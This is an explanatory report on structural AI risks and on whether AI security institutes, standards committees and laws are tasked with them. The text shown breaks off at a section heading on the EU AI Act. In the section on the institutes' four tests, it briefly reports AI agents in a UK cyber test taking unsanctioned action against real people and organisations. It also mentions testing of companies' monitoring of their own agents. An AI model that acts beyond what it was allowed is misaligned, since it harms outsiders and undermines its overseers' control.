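# Why structural AI risks fall between the mandates of security and standards institutions

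## What are structural AI risks, and what does it mean for an institution to own one?

Structural AI risks come from how artificial intelligence changes incentives, power or institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. An AI system can contribute to such a harm even when it works as intended and its users obey every rule. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test advanced AI models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute). Organisations such as ISO/IEC, the joint committee of two international standards organisations, have been writing technical standards for AI. Most of this work concerns the systems themselves, which leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for harms that arise from the setting in which people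 build and use them.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural AI risk goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) on the law and security website Lawfare. Analysts at the time tended to sort AI risks into accidents and misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this missed a great deal. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse happens when a person uses AI for a harmful purpose, such as faking a video of a politician to disrupt an election.

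Structural risks are harder to picture, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. Europe's railway schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies fast and completely or not at all. One prominent interpretation is that this helped turn a crisis of largely defensive decisions into a continental war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it much easier to find missile launchers and submarines, a state that fears losing them has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

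A more careful engineer might prevent the car crash, and arresting the forger might stop the video, but changing what one actor does often barely reduces a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

The setting in which a technology is developed also affects the technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Even a plain accident can therefore have structural causes, which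 makes it hard to decide which risks count as structural.

### Is the category too broad to assign to anyone?

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) classifies structural risks by what comes first in the chain of causes. It can be the social setting, as when race pressure leads a company to release a model before testing it properly, or the AI system, as when recommendation algorithms shift what people believe. The two can also reinforce each other, as when companies hurry to stay ahead, governments invest heavily for national security, and the money makes the companies hurry more. Kilian identifies trust, power and incentives as the underlying forces in all three cases.

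Kilian concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a category, and notes that some researchers think most AI risks are structural. Clarke and Whittlestone had already argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) that if any risk can be viewed from a structural perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural or how much effort "structural risk" deserves. Clarke later even called the label an unnecessary abstraction in the comments, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three.

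In a discussion of Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger accepted this point about rhetoric but thought the structural description was often more accurate. Without it, people conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

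The objection seems right that an agency can't usefully be made responsible for "structure" in general. It applies less to particular structural risks, because an agency can be told to monitor how concentrated the AI industry is, or whether developers are shortening their safety tests.

"Systemic risk" is a related term that only partly overlaps with structural risk, and it has several meanings. In finance it is a risk to the whole financial system. In the EU AI Act it is a defined class of large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Critics surveyed in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) object that the Act blends technical and social risk into something hard to measure. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary of an international evidence review, lists systemic risks alongside malicious use and malfunction,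 with labour-market effects as its example. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared national rules and counted a duty to assess systemic risk only if the risk arose from the AI systems and not from market structure at large, so a country could meet that criterion without examining who controls the AI market.

### Power concentration, competitive dynamics and governance failure

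Power concentration means AI giving a few companies, officials or states economic or political power that others can no longer check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting a catastrophe from such concentration must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) argues that if the AI boom ends in a crash like those of the railroads, dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. This could happen even if every purchase were legal and every model worked. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.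 Faulty models therefore play no part in this estimate either, but it rests largely on gut judgement and some of the routes would presumably involve breaking laws, so Wheeler's case is the clearer example of a structural risk.

Competitive dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster, or spend less on safety, than each would choose if the others held back too. Suppose two companies would each like to test a new model for three months. If each expects the other to release after one month, it would lose customers by waiting, while most of the benefit of further testing would go to the public. So both release after a month. Neither has broken a rule and both models may work fine, but the margin for error is smaller than either company wanted. States face the same problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the US to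 pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed.

Governance failure occurs when rules or oversight come too late, are not enforced, or serve those they should constrain. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to this critic, it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. Even if every signatory kept its word and every model worked as intended, the public would have no independent way of knowing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure without negligence or malice, which is another reason to distrust internal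 checks. The argument draws on three earlier technological disasters, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

All three risks appear, in slightly different words, in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a widely used catalogue that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds. Its entry for power is broader than the definition above because it includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Together, two later studies that used the catalogue allow a rough comparison of experts' concern about each risk with the US government's attention to it.

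*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments add no further safeguards. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents and counted how many mentioned each risk and how many set out real measures against it.

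| Risk | Experts' mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power concentration | 18% | 21 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 251 | 41 |
| Governance failure | about 14% | 267 | 107 |

Neither set of figures is very reliable. The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than most, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The documents include bills that never passed and leave out general laws such as antitrust statutes, which probably partly explains why so few documents cover power. A language model classified the documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository website warns that it tends to report coverage wherever a text uses governance language, so the figure of 267 may be too high. Still, only a very large error could close the gap between 21 documents and 251.

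The evidence on timing is weaker. Hung and colleagues found that some measures took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment, while fewer than 100 days separated the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But the 664-day case was a provision on weather research fellowships in a flood-monitoring act. It is some evidence of how fast Congress works, though not of how fast it would pass urgent safety law.

### Four tests of ownership

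Hung and colleagues observe that the gaps tend to occur where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where there is no "clear locus of responsibility". For most risks, the experts in the survey gave developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5. But the second group includes governments, regulators and standards bodies, and the score combines three matters: who should lead, who has the skills and resources, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Saeri and colleagues themselves warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared by many actors ends up with none of them.

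In a stricter sense, a body owns a risk if it is authorised to act on the risk, tasked with monitoring it, given the means to do both, and answerable for failure. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, meets all four conditions, at least on paper.

| Test | Question to ask | Aircraft safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Can the body act, even against the wishes of those it oversees? | The FAA can refuse to certify a design and can ground a fleet. |
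| Task | Must it watch for the risk, even if nobody complains? | Federal law directs the FAA to promote safe flight and set minimum standards. |
| Means | Does it have the staff, money and information? | The FAA has inspectors, engineers and a budget, and manufacturers must report certain defects to it. |
| Accountability | Who makes it answer for failure? | The separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and Congress can question the FAA's head. |

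Each of these conditions matters. Without authority, a body assigned the task can write reports but can't make anyone act on them. If no one has assigned it the task, it may do nothing for years without neglecting any duty, even if it has the authority to act.

Passing all four does not guarantee success either. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. But because the FAA owned the risk, investigators and legislators knew which agency to question afterwards. The FAA grounded the aircraft, and Congress changed the certification rules in 2020.

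Aviation is an easy case in one respect, because a crash is hard to miss. The gradual loss of checks on a powerful company is harder to see, and people may disagree for years about whether it has happened. The accountability test for a structural risk therefore probably requires someone to decide in advance what would count as failure. Saeri and colleagues note that other dangerous industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make responsible parties protect the public, and that comparable mechanisms for AI are just emerging or absent.

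### Security institutes, standards bodies and regulators

The institutions that might own an AI risk differ most in their authority. A security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The OECD's *AI Safety Institutes*, written in 2024 when most of them still had "safety" in their names, lists their main functions as evaluating systems, doing basic research and sharing information, and notes that they may depend on companies' voluntary commitments for access to models. A standards body, such as ISO/IEC or Europe's CEN-CENELEC, writes technical standards by consensus among its participants. Companies can generally ignore these standards unless a law, contract or customer requires them. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) described the AI risk framework that ISO/IEC was then drafting as voluntary. A regulator applies binding law and can compel companies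 to act and punish them. The EU's AI Office, for example, can request information from model providers and apply sanctions under the AI Act. These categories overlap somewhat, since the AI Office also has a safety unit that does much the same work as a security institute.

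## What are AI security institutes told to do?

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 and removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The institutes' mandates come largely from ministers' announcements and the institutes' web pages, so a later minister could probably widen or narrow them without new legislation.

### From AISI to CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, lists model evaluations, deepfake detection and model security among the institute's early work. The institute also addressed national security early on by starting a taskforce that brought in experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National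 Security Agency (NSA) to test models, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out six duties for the center and includes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

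The center got its latest name, CAISSI, after an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the legal definition stayed the same. The center's duties also stayed the same, almost word for word. CAISSI is separate from the Super Intelligence Force, whose formation CBS News reported that October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

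NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current version of the six duties. In short, CAISSI has to:

1. develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
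3. assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
4. look for vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
5. coordinate testing with other agencies, including the military and the intelligence agencies;
6. represent US interests abroad, by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

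The second duty comes with an instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can demonstrate that a model helps amateurs write malware by giving it to one group of amateurs and comparing their results with those of a group without it. CAISSI's latest draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers this kind of measurement. But no test of a model can demonstrate that the company that owns it has become too powerful, or that the company cut its testing short because a rival was about to release a model.

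However, the instruction applies only to the national security tests, and the words "such as" leave its list open. It doesn't stop CAISSI from examining something less demonstrable under another duty.

The third duty, on international competition, is the obvious candidate for covering structural risks. A thorough assessment could include whether developers are spending less on safety to keep up, but the published assessments mostly measure who is ahead. In July 2026, for example, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. The federal government states on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Its officials would presumably find it awkward to report that the race itself is the danger.

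The sixth duty might even require CAISSI to oppose a measure that could reduce power concentration. If a European regulator ordered an American developer to give competitors access to its model, CAISSI would have to assess whether the order was burdensome and unnecessary and, if so, argue against it. American dominance of standards would also give one country more influence over AI, although influence over technical standards falls far short of unchecked power.

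CAISI has little money for its tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put CAISI's budget at about $15 million in 2026 and estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry them all out. IFP was arguing for more funding, so its estimate may be high. But even the $84 million budget includes no money for work on market power at home or the effect of competition on safety, so CAISI could do everything IFP wants and still not address these risks.

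In a June 2026 executive order meant to steer how companies deploy their most capable models, the White House gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rather than to the center.

### What British ministers ruled in and out

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK institute in February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

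Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said that his department handled bias and discrimination through a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Ministers had therefore assigned at least one of the excluded subjects elsewhere, but they did not mention market power or racing between developers.

Kyle warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. This covers accidents and misuse but leaves out structural risks. He also spoke of protecting democratic institutions, but from people who would use AI against them. A company or government that gained too much power by legal means would not obviously count as such a threat.

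Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" under its new name, and in one respect it soon became broader. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk. Four were cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The fifth, human influence, concerns AI that manipulates or deceives people. The sixth, societal resilience, was new that year and covers risks that emerge as AI systems "interact with economic and societal structures", which is close to a definition of structural risk.

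### Does the UK institute already study structural risks?

The AI Security Institute's work covers structural risks to some extent, so a security institute can evidently take them on if asked. Its societal resilience agenda includes three such risks: instability in markets where many AI agents interact, threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, and widespread overreliance on AI. The government also gave the societal resilience team a standing task, which *Navigating the uncharted*, a July 2025 post from the institute, describes as monitoring how people deploy advanced AI and giving the government risk assessments.

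The team has chosen among them, though, and began with four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. It picked harms it thought it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate", and other agencies also prefer measurable work. Power concentration, competitive dynamics and governance failure were not among the four priorities or the other risks the team said it wanted to watch.

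Its largest published study so far, Stein's *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 software tools that let AI agents do things such as edit files or use websites. The tools were all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and the institute wanted to learn what tasks people give to agents. Similar monitoring could show how much of the economy depends on models from the same two or three companies, which would be useful evidence about power concentration, but the institute did not set out to measure this.

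The human influence team's work is more closely related to political power. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025, and a study of how people use chatbots for political information. The team has also studied flattery by chatbots and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. If chatbots can shift political opinions, whoever controls the most popular ones may gain influence over elections. The research agenda mentions subtle influence "for commercial or political ends". However, the experiments measure how persuasive the systems are and don't examine who controls them or what could restrain that person.

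The AI Security Institute has also paid outside researchers to study societal risks. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for "systemic safety", using "systemic" in a different sense from both finance and the EU AI Act. It lists projects on disinformation during security incidents and on how AI agents, rather than AI companies, behave in competitive and cooperative games.

Some of the institute's technical work is relevant to governance failure. In 2026 it tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. It has published nothing comparable on regulators acting too late or becoming too close to the industry.

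The AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people were trusting agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Vallance's BBC article on the release, *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, reported that the institute saw its task as studying societal impacts closely linked to AI's abilities, not more "diffuse" economic or environmental effects. Power concentration would probably count as diffuse on this view, because it depends on ownership, capital and law as well as on what models can do.

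None of the posts the institute listed up to late October 2026 has a title or summary about who controls AI companies or about competition eroding safety. This is fairly good evidence that neither subject is a priority, but people there could still be working on them, because the institute keeps some of its research objectives confidential.

### Other institutes and the international network

Most other institutes resemble the British and American ones. CFG described those in Japan, Singapore and France as mainly research bodies, and predicted that the institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarised a comparison by Araujo, Fort and Guest, who found that the first institutes had very little regulatory authority and were not meant to handle all of AI governance. The exception is the EU's AI Office, a regulator that later took on the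 duties of a safety institute.

An international network could in principle address racing between states in ways no national institute can alone. CFG reported that governments and companies at the 2024 Seoul summit agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from advanced models. If everyone had to stop at the same threshold, a developer would lose less by stopping.

The network that grew out of that summit was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in July its members met in Seoul again to work on best practice in evaluation. This work may help, since shared thresholds would need reliable evaluations, but agreeing on how to measure a model does not commit anyone to stop. The UK institute's 2026 agreement with its new Australian counterpart also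 covers evaluation methods and the exchange of findings.

### How the institutes fare on the four tests

The table applies the four tests of ownership. The task test has a separate row for each of the three risks because its answers vary most from risk to risk.

| Test | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | International network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | No; companies cooperate voluntarily | No; it tests models by agreement | Yes, within the AI Act | No |
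| Task: power concentration | No | No | Depends how far the Act's "systemic risk" stretches | No |
| Task: competitive dynamics | Partly; it must assess international competition, but not its effect on safety | No | Depends how far the Act's "systemic risk" stretches | No |
| Task: governance failure | No | No, though it tests some companies' internal monitoring | Partly; it must enforce the Act | No |
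| Means | About $15 million a year | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | €46.5 million at its start, and power to request information | Members' own staff and budgets |
| Accountability | To Congress, through the Commerce Department | To Parliament, through the technology secretary | To the European Parliament, through the Commission | Members answer to their own governments |

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best equipped of these institutes, and it has access to leading models before their release, which few outsiders get. This access helps it study models, but to study power concentration it would need contracts, ownership records and data on who depends on whom. Companies have no obligation to provide these.

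The entries for accountability overstate how far the institutes can be held to account. Legislators can question a minister about an institute's work, but they can hardly blame the institute for failing to prevent a harm that nobody asked it to monitor. Ministers have no fixed duty to act on an institute's findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says only that the findings will "inform policy decisions". Even within its remit, the UK institute has no separate investigator of the kind that aviation has. When AI agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 2026, the institute investigated the incident and published the results itself.

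### What the mandates forbid, omit and allow

Neither the British nor the American mandate forbids work on the three risks. UK ministers excluded only bias and freedom of speech, and they described these as outside the institute's focus rather than banning work on them. CAISI's duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation could lead it to oppose another country's remedy for one of the three risks, but it could still study that risk.

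Structural risks go uncovered mostly because the mandates omit them. Neither the American nor the British mandate mentions concentration of power in the AI industry as a danger, and neither assigns its institute to check whether regulators are keeping up. The American mandate treats international competition as a contest to assess, and the British research agenda does not include it.

Both mandates allow the institutes to do more. The UK institute says its list of risk areas may change, and its societal resilience team is looking for new risks to track. The institute could start counting how many hospitals and banks rely on the same AI supplier. CAISSI could use its duty on competition to report whether developers are shortening their safety tests. Neither would need a new law, though CAISSI might need political support. But they aren't required to do this work, and the UK institute could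 also drop its work on financial instability without breaking any rule, since the resilience team chose that priority itself.

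## Can a technical standard address a structural risk?

The main AI standards committees have broader mandates than the security institutes. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO/IEC, covers standardisation "in the area of Artificial Intelligence", and JTC 21, run jointly by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, has to address "European market and societal needs". Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists both scopes. Either committee could take up power concentration under its current mandate, but it is less clear that either could write a useful standard on the subject, because a standard consists mainly of requirements that someone must be able to check.

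### From proposal to certificate

By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on another 48. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, and companies have no vote of their own. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a standard normally goes through six steps:

1. A national body or another eligible group proposes the standard. Two-thirds of the active members that vote must approve, and at least four or five of them must promise to send experts.
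2. A working group of experts writes a draft. Most of them serve in a personal capacity, even though a national body appointed them.
3. The committee circulates the draft for comments, usually for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. Its chair then judges whether there is consensus, which requires the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest but not unanimity.
4. All national bodies can vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
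5. If the committee makes technical changes after that, members usually vote on a final draft under the same thresholds.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

A "no" vote in step 4 or 5 counts only if it comes with technical comments. If a country feared that a standard would entrench the largest AI companies, it would have to find a technical objection or vote against the proposal in step 1, where any written justification is enough.

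After a standard is published, conformity assessment determines whether a company meets it. The company can do this itself or hire an independent certifier. ISO and IEC don't certify anyone, but in 2025 they published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers.

The European procedure is similar, except that the resulting standard can have legal force. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, JTC 21 drafts it, outsiders can comment, and the national members vote. Commission officials then check the text against the law and, if satisfied, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. Companies may still prove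 compliance in other ways.

### Where the EU's AI standards stand

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the first of these standards to complete the procedure. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October.

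In July the standards on logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias were still drafts. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had tried to save time by letting the AI standards skip the final vote if the earlier one went well. Even so, the draft risk management standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not reach national members for comment until May 2026. When the European Union amended the AI Act that year, it noted the delayed standards and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

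Even when the set of standards is complete, it will cover what particular AI systems do to people but not who controls the AI market, because the Commission's request didn't include market control.

### Five possible clauses

CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* tells drafters to write "objectively verifiable requirements". CEN and CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), a training presentation, gives a model clause that a slicing machine must not exceed 70 decibels. The manufacturer can make the machine quieter, and anyone with a sound meter can check. A workable requirement therefore needs a party that must comply, something that party controls, and a test. Tests that assessors couldn't reproduce and wording that allowed arbitrary choices were among the main reasons European drafts failed their assessments between January 2024 and November 2025.

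The clauses below and their figures are invented. Each clause names a developer as the party that must comply, so the clauses differ only in control and testing.

| Possible clause | Does the developer control it? | Can an assessor check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer shall not gain power that others cannot check. | No; it also depends on rivals, customers and courts | No; nobody has agreed on a threshold |
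| A developer shall not supply more than 30% of the AI models that hospitals use. | Partly | Only with every supplier's sales records |
| A developer shall not shorten safety tests because of competition. | Yes | No; the assessor can't observe the reason |
| A developer shall test each model for at least 90 days before release. | Yes | Yes, from dated records |
| A developer shall log who accesses a model's weights, and when, and keep the logs for a year. | Yes | Yes, by accessing the weights and inspecting the log |

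The 30% limit is more precise than a ban on unchecked power, but a developer could exceed it overnight because a rival went bankrupt, and would then have to turn hospitals away. The choice of 30% over 20% or 50% is also arbitrary, and AI companies on the committee could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the number chosen. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards also favours requirements on a product over requirements on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is an exception because the AI Act itself requires a quality management system.

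The limit would probably raise legal problems too. IEC and ISO's *Competition Law Guidelines for Participants* allow competitors to write standards together but not to fix prices or divide up customers and markets. CEN and CENELEC warn participants that anti-competitive behaviour is illegal even when unintentional. If AI companies on a committee set each other's maximum share of hospital customers, they would come very close to dividing the market. They could still legally discuss how to measure a hospital's dependence on its supplier, provided they didn't discuss prices or customer plans.

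The two clauses on testing show how much depends on wording. A developer that cut its tests from three months to one could say that automation had made them faster, and that might be true. An assessor can't observe the developer's motive, though internal emails might sometimes reveal it. The 90-day clause avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on motive. It is crude, since ten days of good tests may be worth more than 90 days of poor ones, but it would make it harder for a developer to skimp on testing.

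The clause's main weakness is that the standard is voluntary, so a developer racing its rivals could ignore it. The clause could help slow the race if a law made the 90 days compulsory for every developer, although developers abroad might still gain an advantage.

The clause on logging access to a model's weights is easy by comparison. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A year is an arbitrary period for keeping the logs, but few companies would fight hard over it, so a committee could agree on a period. SC 42 and JTC 21 were both drafting standards on logging in July 2026. Logs might even help a little against power concentration, for example by revealing that an executive had secretly used a model to spy on critics, but someone outside the company would need the right to read them.

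Standards could probably do more to limit the concentration of power by making it easier to change suppliers. If AI companies used a common format for customers' data and instructions, a hospital could leave a dominant supplier at lower cost. Each requirement could be as mundane and easy to check as a decibel limit, and none would need to mention power. But a dominant company might get its own format adopted as the standard, which could strengthen its position.

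### Standards that mention society

Some standards and frameworks call for organisations to consider their effects on society. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, and certifiers can audit companies against it. It requires a company to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. The accompanying guidance mentions effects on jobs, trade and the legislative process, so a company would struggle to argue that economic and political effects are out of scope.

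A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification decides which risks to accept. It could record that hospitals were becoming dependent on it, accept this risk and still pass the audit, because the auditor examines how the company manages AI and doesn't decide how much dependence society should tolerate. The standard also defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and a company might well regard a dominant market position as good. The European Commission rejected the standard as a basis for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard's concept of risk was too different from the Act's.

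ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to carry out impact assessments of AI systems. It is guidance, so a company can't fail it. It also covers AI systems one at a time, which makes some structural risks hard to see. Suppose ten banks each assess the same popular model and each reasonably concludes that buying it would do society no harm. If the model then fails, all ten banks are affected at once, but no single bank was responsible for assessing their combined reliance on it.

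ISO 26000, a 2010 guide to social responsibility, comes closest to addressing power. It advises organisations to compete fairly and avoid undue political influence. But ISO states that the guide is unsuitable for certification or regulation, so no certifier or regulator checks whether companies that endorse it follow it.

NIST, the agency that houses CAISSI, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework asks organisations to govern, map, measure and manage risks. Its examples of harm include damage to democratic participation and to the global financial system, which are much broader than the harm from a faulty product. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's *Super intelligence* page still listed it at the end of September 2026.

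These documents may still be useful after something has gone wrong. A company that wrote down in 2026 that its customers could no longer leave would find it hard to argue in court in 2030 that nobody could have known. However, companies that expect this may write down less.

### Should standards committees decide such questions?

Even if a committee found a checkable clause on power, it might be the wrong group to adopt it. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised a broader version of this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that the draft law's requirements were so general that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, civil society groups have limited influence there, and the European Parliament can't veto a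 standard.

When software ranks job applicants, someone has to decide how much more often it may wrongly reject women than men before it counts as biased. Engineers can measure the difference, but they have no special authority to say what difference is acceptable.

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman answers part of this criticism. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the draft AI standards. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a bad standard or write its own specifications instead. National governments and the Parliament can formally object after publication, but the Commission decides what to do next, so they have no veto. The Commission also concedes that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements, so the committee still makes the choice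 where the law is vague.

The two sides also disagree about who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says that large technology companies dominate it. The Commission cites a 2025 internal questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and even the Commission has no official figures. A headcount would not measure influence anyway, and some of the "independent" experts might be consultants with industry clients.

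Smaller interests take part in standards work, but the national bodies hold the votes that approve a standard. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund their work and gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards activities.

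The complainant wants conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objects that such rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the technical expertise with them. That expertise is a good reason to include AI companies when a committee decides how to test a log, but a much weaker reason to let them help decide how large an AI company may become.

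Greater openness would at least let outsiders see who made which choice. The EU's top court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission says the ruling doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. In November 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

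## Do broader AI laws and company policies cover structural risks?

A law might cover a risk that a standards committee can't write a standard for, because laws don't have to consist of clauses that an assessor can check. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the obvious candidate. It binds companies that supply AI in the EU wherever they are based, and its rules for the most capable models cover harm to "society as a whole".

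### How the AI Act narrows systemic risk

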